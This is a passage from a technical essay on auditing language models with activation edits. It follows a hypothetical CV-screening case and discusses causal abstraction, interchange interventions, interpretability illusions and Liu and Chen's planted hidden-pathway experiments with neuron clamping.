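- Layers 1 to 15 have run as before, so any reading of a career break as maternity leave remains in the hidden state, along a different direction from the one erased.
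- Layers 17 to 32 compute from the edited states, so whatever they derive from the erased direction changes. But the states may still represent the name Anna, and the later layers can work out her gender from it again.

Editing only the last position would leave even more unchanged. In the next layer, that position could recover her gender from the unedited state at the name. The model can also recover it from its own reasoning if it writes that out before it answers. Once it writes "she", that word becomes part of its input, so the auditor has to edit the states at the new words too.

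Leftovers like these can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model starts every candidate with a score of 1, and a positive final score means "yes". The model subtracts 2 for women and 3 for a two-year break. It adds the 3 back if it has classified the break as maternity leave, which it does before layer 16 and only for women.

| Run | Start | Woman | Break | Maternity leave | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
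| Anna's CV | 1 | −2 | −3 | +3 | −1 | No |
| "Woman" erased in layer 16 | 1 | 0 | −3 | +3 | 1 | Yes |
| Same CV with a man's name | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 | No |

The edited run gives a "yes" because the model no longer penalises Anna for being a woman but still excuses her break as maternity leave. No ordinary applicant gets both advantages. A man with the same CV would do worse than Anna did.

The auditor still found a real effect, since the model subtracts 2 for women and erasing the direction removed that penalty. Researchers in causal inference call this a direct effect, meaning the effect of gender with its other consequences held fixed. The total effect lets those consequences change as well, and here it has the opposite sign. So the model did penalise Anna for being a woman, but it would not have accepted this CV from a man. The report to Anna's employer should specify which effect it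 describes.

Editing an earlier layer would let how the model interprets the break change too. But the model may not yet have combined the name, the pronouns and the football club into a representation of gender, so there may be little for the auditor to erase. She could erase gender in every layer, but she would need a good direction for each one, and each additional edit could change something else.

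### Changing the causes as well

The counterfactuals discussed so far are interventionist, meaning that they set a variable to a new value and leave its causes unchanged. Backtracking counterfactuals instead keep all the equations and trace the new value back to earlier differences that would have led to it. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) finds these differences by searching for noise terms as close as possible to the real ones, measuring the distance separately for each term.

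What would the loan applicant's score have been if she had had savings of 23 instead of 20? On the interventionist reading, her income stays at 40 and her score is $40 + 46 = 86$. On the backtracking reading, changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ in the two noise terms have to account for the extra savings, so $0.3\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 = 3$. Suppose that $U_1$ typically varies by 10 between people and $U_2$ by 3, and that the search minimises

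$$\left(\frac{\Delta_1}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta_2}{3}\right)^2$$

The solution is $\Delta_1 = 5$ and $\Delta_2 = 1.5$. She would have earned 45 and saved a little more than people with that income usually do, and her score would have been $45 + 46 = 91$. A different distance measure would split the change between income and saving habits differently, so the answer depends partly on the choice of measure, which the facts do not determine.

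If a model always gives its most probable answer, only the input is left to revise. A backtracking counterfactual for Anna is therefore the CV, as similar as possible to hers, that would have led the model to represent the applicant as a man. All layers and positions are then consistent with one another, because they are all computed from the same text. The search has to aim for a particular reading of gender rather than the exact state the auditor created, since Mishra and colleagues' theorems imply that almost no steered state can be produced by any prompt.

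In the invented model, the third row of the table is such a counterfactual if a new name is the smallest change that works. Its result and the edited run's are both correct, but they differ because the edit isolates how the model uses gender after layer 16, while the new CV also includes how the earlier layers use it.

### Testing whether a hidden variable plays a causal role

All of this assumes the auditor knows which part of the hidden state represents gender and what the model derives from it. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing such assumptions. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

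The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers patch part of the network and compare its output with a prediction. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers. The model might add the first two numbers and then the third, or it might add the last two first. Suppose the base input is $2 + 3 + 4$ and the source is $5 + 1 + 8$. Under the first hypothesis, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's gives $6 + 4 = 10$. Under the second, it gives $2 + 9 = 11$. The researcher then patches the part of the network thought to hold the partial sum and checks which answer the model produces.

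Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b}\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs of base and source inputs, $N_{s \to b}$ is the network's answer after the patch, and $A_{s \to b}$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

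Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. Between those layers, the hypotheses about partial sums were accurate for some inputs but not others. The hypothesis that the model starts by adding the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 can only attend to earlier words. Networks may therefore follow different procedures for different inputs, and the researchers suggest combining several simple algorithms to describe them.

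How informative a high IIA is depends on the hypothesis being tested. The hypothesis that the model adds all three numbers at once had perfect IIA in every layer, including those where no addition had taken place. Its one intermediate variable is the final answer, so a perfect score shows only that the patched part of the state carries everything the answer needs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in the general theory, a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under matching interventions without this establishing where in the network each variable is. Constructive abstraction, a stricter notion, requires each variable to have its own separate part of the network.

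For Anna's model, the auditor could write an algorithm with gender, the career break and the interpretation of the break as separate variables. She could then swap gender alone between pairs of CVs and check whether the model's answers change as the algorithm predicts. If she left out the interpretation of the break, the algorithm would make wrong predictions for candidates with breaks, which would give her a reason to look for the missing variable.

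### Matching any algorithm to any network

Before a swap, researchers usually describe the hidden state in new coordinates, because a concept seldom has a neuron to itself. An alignment map does this translation and has to be reversible. In DAS, it is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

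- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions indicate why this works. Since each input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from that state and assign it whatever values the algorithm would compute. After the swap, the map can produce a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the final state into an answer.

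The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers, the usual architecture of language models, if they compute with exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory, but they expect it to hold in practice. In experiments, they found near-perfect matches even for networks that break the fifth. They gave small Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Only the two larger models learned to do this, but with flexible maps, the swaps followed the proposed algorithm 100% of the time even in untrained models of every size, which had random weights.

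One reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own ability. But this restriction assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, which may not always be true. An auditor who uses only linear maps may therefore miss algorithms that the network implements, though lifting the restriction risks false positives. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn some of the task themselves.

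Another reply is that a good match should hold for new inputs. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its states to the steps of that computation. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to work out which mappings to accept is to study generalisation and prediction.

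Testing on new inputs rules out a map that has memorised its examples, but it is less clear that such testing and linearity are enough together. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even a linear map can combine two unrelated directions: one that varies between inputs but has no effect on the output in question, and one that affects the output for other reasons. In their hypothetical example, a neuron added to a language model records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but no other part of the model uses it.

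With invented numbers, suppose the neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and that a second coordinate controls the verb, with −0.5 giving "is" and +0.5 giving "are". "The man next to the counter" has the state $(-1, -0.5)$, and "The woman next to the counter" has $(1, -0.5)$. The model continues both with "is". Now patch the man's state with the woman's along the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two states is $(2, 0)$, and its component along $u$ is $(1, 1)$, so the patched state is

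$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0,\; 0.5)$$

and the verb becomes "are". It looks as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural, although it never does. Both coordinates vary on ordinary sentences, so this differs from the hidden pathway in Grant and colleagues' network, where the unit responsible was inactive on every natural input.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They trained DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. A difference of averages carries less of this risk, as it does with adversarial directions. But the part of the auditor's direction that distinguishes men's CVs from women's may still not be the part that flips Anna's decision.

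### Comparing the edit with a rewritten text

Replacing "man" with "woman" in the text immediately shows that the connection between gender and verbs is false, because the model still continues with "is". A real change to the input also affects every layer and position, so the auditor can compare her edit with it.

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) wrote an algorithm that changes the gender or number of a noun in a Spanish sentence, along with every word that has to agree with it. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The programmer's article and adjective change with the noun, while the article before "código" stays the same. The algorithm uses the sentence's grammatical structure as a causal model to find which words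 to change.

Amini and colleagues chose this approach partly because they think it is often impossible to ensure that an edit to a model's representations changes only the intended property. Using their rewritten sentences, they found that the language model RoBERTa was much more likely to predict the adjective for "beautiful" with feminine nouns and "rational" with masculine ones. They also tested classifiers that detect gender in the representation of a whole sentence. These were over 90% accurate on the original sentences but only about 60% accurate, close to chance, when the data included the rewritten versions. The classifiers had apparently relied on other features that correlate with gender, which the rewriting left unchanged.

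Amini and colleagues' algorithm applies grammatical rules without taking meaning into account, so it turns a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies into one about a man who did. This is useful to them because they want to separate grammatical gender from what usually accompanies it. But text edits can also produce a man on maternity leave. If Anna's CV mentions her maternity leave, the auditor has to decide whether the man's version should mention paternity leave, an unexplained break or no break at all.

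Texts that a steered model writes have similar problems. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer SAE features while a model writes, to study how features of a text affect its readers. They call the results "quasi-counterfactuals" because steering usually changes related features as well. One can correct for this by using a numerical summary of each text to compare texts that are otherwise alike. But a good summary also captures the steered feature, so no two texts have matching summaries and differ in that feature. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the feature from the summary first, which clearly improved the estimates in simulations with known effects. The auditor faces the same trade-off when she chooses what to hold fixed. If she holds too little fixed, she counts side effects as effects of gender, but if she holds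 too much fixed, she removes part of gender's real effect.

The auditor can compare her edit with a change of name on the paired CVs she used to find her direction. For each CV $i$, let $t_i$ be the change in the model's score when she replaces the woman's name with the man's, and $e_i$ the change when she keeps the woman's name and erases the "woman" direction. The average disagreement is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert e_i - t_i \rvert$$

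In the invented model, erasing the direction raises Anna's score by 2, while changing her name lowers it by 1, so the two effects differ by 3. For a woman without a career break, each change raises the score by 2. Erasing the direction is therefore a good guide to how the model treats women without career breaks, but a poor one for women like Anna.

In average results like those of Karvonen and Marks, errors in opposite directions can cancel, so an edit could match the average gap between groups and still be wrong about many individual candidates. Taking the absolute difference for each CV prevents this cancellation.

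A name also carries information about age, class and ethnicity, so $t_i$ is not a pure measure of gender either. The auditor can use several names of each gender and record how much the score changes between two women's names. If the results from the edit and the text differ by about that much, the difference is no reason to doubt her edit. If they differ by much more, she can sort the CVs by features such as career breaks to see where they differ.

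## Faithfulness: did the edited run use the model's own mechanism?

An edit can flip a decision through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use, which makes it valid but not faithful. The three counterfactual sevens show how much these standards can differ, because the classifier accepted all three although only one looked like a real seven. Some researchers judge explanations by their fidelity, meaning how well they match the model's predictions. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that every valid counterfactual has perfect fidelity, because it counts as valid only if the model's own prediction changes. Fidelity therefore can't show which of the three images best reflects what the classifier has learned.

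### What a classifier has learned about a class

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it fits the real distribution of the target class, $p(x \mid y')$, and faithful if it fits the distribution that a model with parameters $\theta$ has learned for that class, $p_\theta(x \mid y')$. A faithful counterfactual for the digit seven looks like whatever the model has learned to associate with sevens, which may not resemble the sevens people write.

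A classifier doesn't generate images, but its score for a class, $\ell_\theta(x, y')$, can serve as a measure of how typical an input is of that class. Altmeyer and colleagues start from a random input and update it many times:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\, \nabla_x \ell_\theta(x_j, y') + \epsilon_j r_j$$

The gradient moves the input towards a higher score, the random noise $r_j$ keeps the samples varied, and $\epsilon_j$ sets the size of the step. With $S_\theta$ for a set of inputs sampled in this way,

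$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{|S_\theta|} \sum_{x \in S_\theta} d(x', x)$$

This is the implausibility score with the model's samples in place of real members of the class.

Their own search method, ECCCo, adds two terms to the usual objective. One favours inputs with a high score for the target class, and the other favours inputs on which the model is confident. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. On a dataset of Californian house prices, they compared these with REVISE and with the plain search for a nearest counterfactual (lower is better in both columns):

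| Model explained | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks also trained to model their inputs | Plain search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo gave the most faithful counterfactuals but the least plausible ones. Altmeyer and colleagues see this as a strength, because a model that has learned little about what houses are like should not get realistic explanations. REVISE still gave realistic ones because it uses a second network. When the model had learned more about its inputs, faithful counterfactuals were mostly plausible too, and even REVISE's became more faithful.

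Part of ECCCo's advantage is built into the measure, however, because ECCCo looks for inputs with high scores and the measure compares them with other inputs found by increasing the same scores. The learned distribution can also include things that play no part in any decision, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding an image's brightness to the score of every class, for example, would change no probability or decision, but it would make the sampling drift towards bright images. On handwritten digits, the measure barely separates the methods behind the three sevens. For a simple network, they averaged 0.247, 0.247 and 0.248, and ECCCo averaged 0.243.

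### From inputs to hidden states

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, take up this definition and apply it to an image classifier's own hidden states. On their reading, a classifier learns a way of representing images and a set of boundaries between classes, and a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. They take the last hidden state $h$ and the boundary between the original class and the target class, which consists of the points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$. Then they move the state straight across:

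$$h_k = h - 2k\,\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

At $k = 0.5$ the hidden state lies on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it is the original state reflected across the boundary, with the odds between the two classes reversed. A second network, trained with the classifier frozen, turns each state along this path into an image. Chowdhury and colleagues first trained this network to keep its images close to the original image, but it produced adversarial examples. They then switched to a loss that makes the relative distances between images match those between hidden states.

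Moving the hidden state directly across the boundary is the hidden-state version of searching for a nearest counterfactual, so it may pass through states that no real image produces. But only one linear step separates the last hidden state from the answer, so an edit there has little room to work through an unusual mechanism. There is more room when Anna's auditor edits a middle layer, because half the network still runs afterwards.

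Her explanation therefore needs a stricter kind of faithfulness. The flip has to come from computation the model also carries out on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. An edited state could resemble the model's usual states and still fail this test if a small difference triggered unusual computation later in the run.

### A patch that combines two unrelated directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can fail the test with a network of only three hidden neurons. Given a number $x$, the network computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and then the output

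$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

so it always returns the number it was given. The neuron $h_3$ carries the signal. The neuron $h_1$ is *disconnected*: it varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The neuron $h_2$ is *dormant*: it is always zero on natural inputs, but any other value would change the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in values from a run on the input 5. If the output changes to 5, she might conclude that the patch replaced the network's representation of the input.

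| What she patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the one on $h_3$, although it does not change $h_3$. The two natural states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of this difference along the diagonal direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. That part comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch spreads it over $h_1$ and $h_2$ and so sets $h_2$ to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect on the output.

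Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model has to supply the last word of sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody, the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain components in layers 7 and 8 pass on which of the two names comes first, and that components in later layers use this to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 had seemed to contribute almost nothing. An MLP computes a list of neuron activations and multiplies it by a matrix to get an update to the residual stream. In this model, the matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's activation space are disconnected.

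DAS nevertheless found a direction in this MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's log-odds for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching the whole MLP didn't reduce them at all. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched the rest, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They then ran DAS on the residual stream just after layer 8, through which the information does pass. Patching that direction reduced the log-odds by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. When they removed the part that the later name-copying components can't read, the reduction was still 127.5%.

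Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common because the conditions for them are nearly always present. Suppose one component writes information into the residual stream and a much later one reads it. Every MLP in between receives the stream as input, so its activations will tend to vary with that information even if the MLP doesn't use it. Its output matrix can also push the stream in almost any direction, including the one the later component reads. DAS only has to combine an activation direction that varies with the information and one that changes what the later component reads. Makelov and colleagues still found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that these directions depend little on what the MLP has learned.

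They found that this effect was even stronger with facts, for example when a patch made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such patches closely resemble small weight edits that change a stored fact. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. A network's natural states vary in some directions that the next step ignores, and there is no reason a meaningful direction should exclude them. A direction with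 a large disconnected part may therefore be a good one. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but object to calling them illusions.

To show this, they apply the removal test to $h_3$ in the three-neuron network. Changes along $(0, -1, 2)$ do not affect the output, and the direction of $h_3$, $(0, 0, 1)$, partly overlaps with that vector. Removing the overlap leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the neuron that carries the signal.

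This figure depends on whether the shortened vector is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues use it as it stands, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it. With rescaling, the loss disappears and the output is 5, although Wu and colleagues expect the loss to grow. The test still doesn't work in this network, because the diagonal direction passes as well. The output depends on only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, so removing the disconnected part and rescaling turns both candidates into the same vector. Without rescaling, the diagonal direction even does better than $h_3$, with an output of 2.6.

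$h_3$ may not even be the right answer in this example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the same hidden states in rotated coordinates, with the diagonal direction as one axis. A natural state has the value $x/\sqrt{2}$ along that axis, and the model multiplies this by $\sqrt{2}$ to output $x$. The diagonal direction then carries the whole signal, and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and that different parts of a model do recognisably different jobs.

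Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, DAS reached an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so anyone relying on accuracy would have drawn the right conclusion. They add that a large relative drop in log-odds can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds halve but the answer stays the same.

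That is possible in principle, but GPT-2 normally favors the right name much more strongly than this, with average log-odds of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing those log-odds by 46.7% leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1, and Makelov and colleagues note that a few such components together would change the answer. Looking at probabilities as well as flips can reveal a cause that another one masks, but it also makes Anna's auditor more likely to mistake an effect like the one in the MLP for a real cause.

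The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one known answer and would probably not work for any other fact. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which Geiger co-wrote, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The experiment on names does not have this problem, because Makelov and colleagues tested its direction on new names, places and sentence templates.

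Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch is supposed to show. If the claim is only that a direction can control the output, it doesn't matter how the direction works, and "illusion" is the wrong word. Anna's auditor makes a claim about what happened in the unedited run, so a direction that works only by activating a dormant part of the network would mislead her. Neither side could check its view of GPT-2 against the truth, because nobody knows for certain which mechanism a trained model uses.

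### Planting a pathway

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by adding their own hidden pathways to real language models. They can then switch the pathways off and see which edits needed them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. In one task the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

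A planted unit reads the state $z$ that enters the MLP of a later layer and computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot z - b)$$

The direction $u$ is fixed, and the threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot z$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore inactive on all of these prompts and doesn't change the model's decisions on them. If an edit pushes the state past the threshold, the unit starts to influence the answer. Each configuration has 24 such units. Half read directions in which natural states vary a lot, so an edit can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions in which natural states hardly vary.

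The pathways come in four kinds, which differ in how they affect the rest of the model:

- *Silent* pathways consist of new units that act on the answer directly.
- *Hijacking* pathways drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed* pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them beyond its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

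Liu and Chen then edited the models using whole-state patching, adding differences of averages at various strengths, and applying several versions of DAS. They count an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer and the answer flips back when they switch off the planted pathways.

### Why distance does not find the bad edits

An obvious way to detect edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored this and other methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

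On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. They were the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones. A score of 0.21 means that the edited run that succeeded through the wrong mechanism was closer to natural states in about four of every five pairs. On the verb task, the same measures never scored above 0.62.

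Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can tip the decision through a planted pathway, whereas an edit that succeeds through the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Distance from natural states is more useful when failed edits are included, and it then scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying the edits in which planted pathways supplied most of the margin. But an auditor usually wants to explain an edit that worked, and for those edits a short distance is no reassurance that the model used its own mechanism.

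Another problem is that distance also counts changes that don't affect the answer. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set the threshold for each distance measure so that it caught 90% of the harmful edits. At those thresholds, the measures also flagged between 93% and nearly all of the harmless edits.

### Clamping the rest of the network

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution or HPC, looks at what happens after the edit. It has four steps:

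1. Run the model on many natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Make the edit and note the new answer and its log-odds, $L$.
3. Repeat the edited run, but force every later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer. Call the new log-odds $L_c$.
4. Compare the loss with $M$, the median size of the log-odds on natural prompts.

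$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\!\left(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(L)\,(L - L_c)\right)}{M}$$

Anna's auditor would measure the ranges using CVs that the model accepts. Suppose her edit gives log-odds of 3 in favour of "yes", and a typical decision has log-odds of 4. If clamping lowers the edited log-odds to 2.5, HPC is 0.125, and the "yes" hardly depends on unusual activity. If clamping lowers them to −2, HPC is 1.25 and the answer returns to "no".

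Grant and colleagues built a small network to illustrate hidden pathways. Moving its edited states to the nearest point between natural ones undid both edits, although only one relied on a unit that natural states never activate. Clamping undoes only that edit. On natural A states, unit 1 ranges from 0 to 0.25, unit 2 ranges from 0 to 0.5, and unit 3 is always 0. The clamp sets unit 3 back to 0, so the edit that relied on it loses its whole effect, while the other edit keeps its total of 0.25.

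In the language models, clamping worked well for three of the four kinds of pathway. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC among successful edits, across the four models and both tasks. The last column is for a version that first moves the later activations towards the nearest natural ones, then clamps them.

| Planted pathway | Distance to local surface | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
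|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacking | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because these pathways push neurons out of their natural range, which is what clamping is designed to detect. For silent pathways, clamping practically switches off the planted units, and Liu and Chen also decide which edits were bad by switching off those units. They treat these rows as a check that the method works at all.

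In-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Moving the activations before clamping raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for the Pythia models and for Qwen on verbs. For Qwen on pronouns, this combination scored 0.48, and no other method was reliably better than guessing.

Clamping would also fail to detect an unnatural combination in Grant and colleagues' network. The state $(0, 1, 1, 1)$ activates unit 1 at 0.25 and unit 2 at 0.5. Natural A states produce each of these values, but never both together, so the clamp would change nothing. The man on maternity leave could be a similar case, because he combines two advantages that no real applicant has together. Clamping will not detect that combination if no single neuron leaves its range.

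### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

DAS trains a direction to produce the intended answers, so it should find a planted pathway if that is the easiest way to produce them. Liu and Chen trained it on models that already contained the pathways, and counted the successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin. For the three kinds that push neurons out of range, the shares were:

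| Model | Pronouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on a mechanism that the model never uses on the benchmark prompts. A researcher who saw only the success rate would have taken those successes as evidence about how the model represents gender. DAS used the pathways less on verbs, particularly in GPT-2, where the natural signal for singular and plural is strong. It also used in-range pathways less, and they accounted for only 6 to 25% of its successes on pronouns.

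Training isn't the only cause, because even a direction found in a clean model can activate a hidden pathway if the edit is too strong. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified models, then applied the directions to models with the pathways present, at up to four times the normal strength. On pronouns, planted pathways of the first three kinds still dominated between 31% and 77% of the successes.

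In another version, they barred DAS from the directions in which natural states vary most and from the direction it had found in the clean model. DAS could no longer use most of the genuine signal, but it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of the pronoun examples when out-of-range pathways were present, mostly by using those pathways.

Adding a training penalty for pushing later activations away from those of natural runs with the intended answer helped in GPT-2, the only model where this was tried. On pronouns, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that ran mainly through planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. DAS could evidently use the model's own mechanism when the training discouraged shortcuts. The penalty did not fix the restricted version, in which at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on out-of-range pathways.

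These experiments show what DAS does when a convenient shortcut exists, but not how often such shortcuts occur, because Liu and Chen made their pathways strong enough to affect the results and placed them where edits could reach them. Individual results also vary a lot. When they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

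### Models that nobody has modified

Liu and Chen therefore ran the same edits on the original models and added a third task based on the sentences about Mary and John. This time they measured the share of successful edits with an HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than the log-odds of a typical natural decision. The share was at most 0.2% in any model and task for whole-state patching and for adding a difference of averages. For DAS it was at most 0.8%, and in Qwen it was zero for all the standard edits.

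This is good news for Anna's auditor, who found her direction from averages, because it suggests that edits like hers seldom work by pushing single neurons outside their natural range. But it doesn't settle the dispute over what Makelov and colleagues found. DAS could have relied on combinations of neuron values that are each in range, and Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also expect fewer problems than inside an MLP.

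The restricted version of DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded, it succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The model's genuine signal probably extends over more directions than Liu and Chen excluded, so an edit that works outside the expected directions isn't necessarily using a hidden pathway.

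In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task had an HPC above 1. They all came from edits at the last token that pushed normally active neurons too far. Whole-state patches and differences of averages at the same place produced no such cases. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because they can't switch off a pathway that they didn't plant. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence, since later parts of a model sometimes react to a disturbance and change the answer further.

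To find out what the check can miss, they applied it to the models with planted pathways, where they knew the right answer. Among successes that used the wrong mechanism, it caught between 80% and 94% of those that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low figures for unmodified models are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence against in-range ones.

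The check has other gaps. It covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. In the two largest models, it covers only every second MLP layer. An edit that barely flips the answer could also depend entirely on unusual activity and still have an HPC well below 1. The tasks use short sentences with two possible answers, whereas a CV gives the model far more information to combine.

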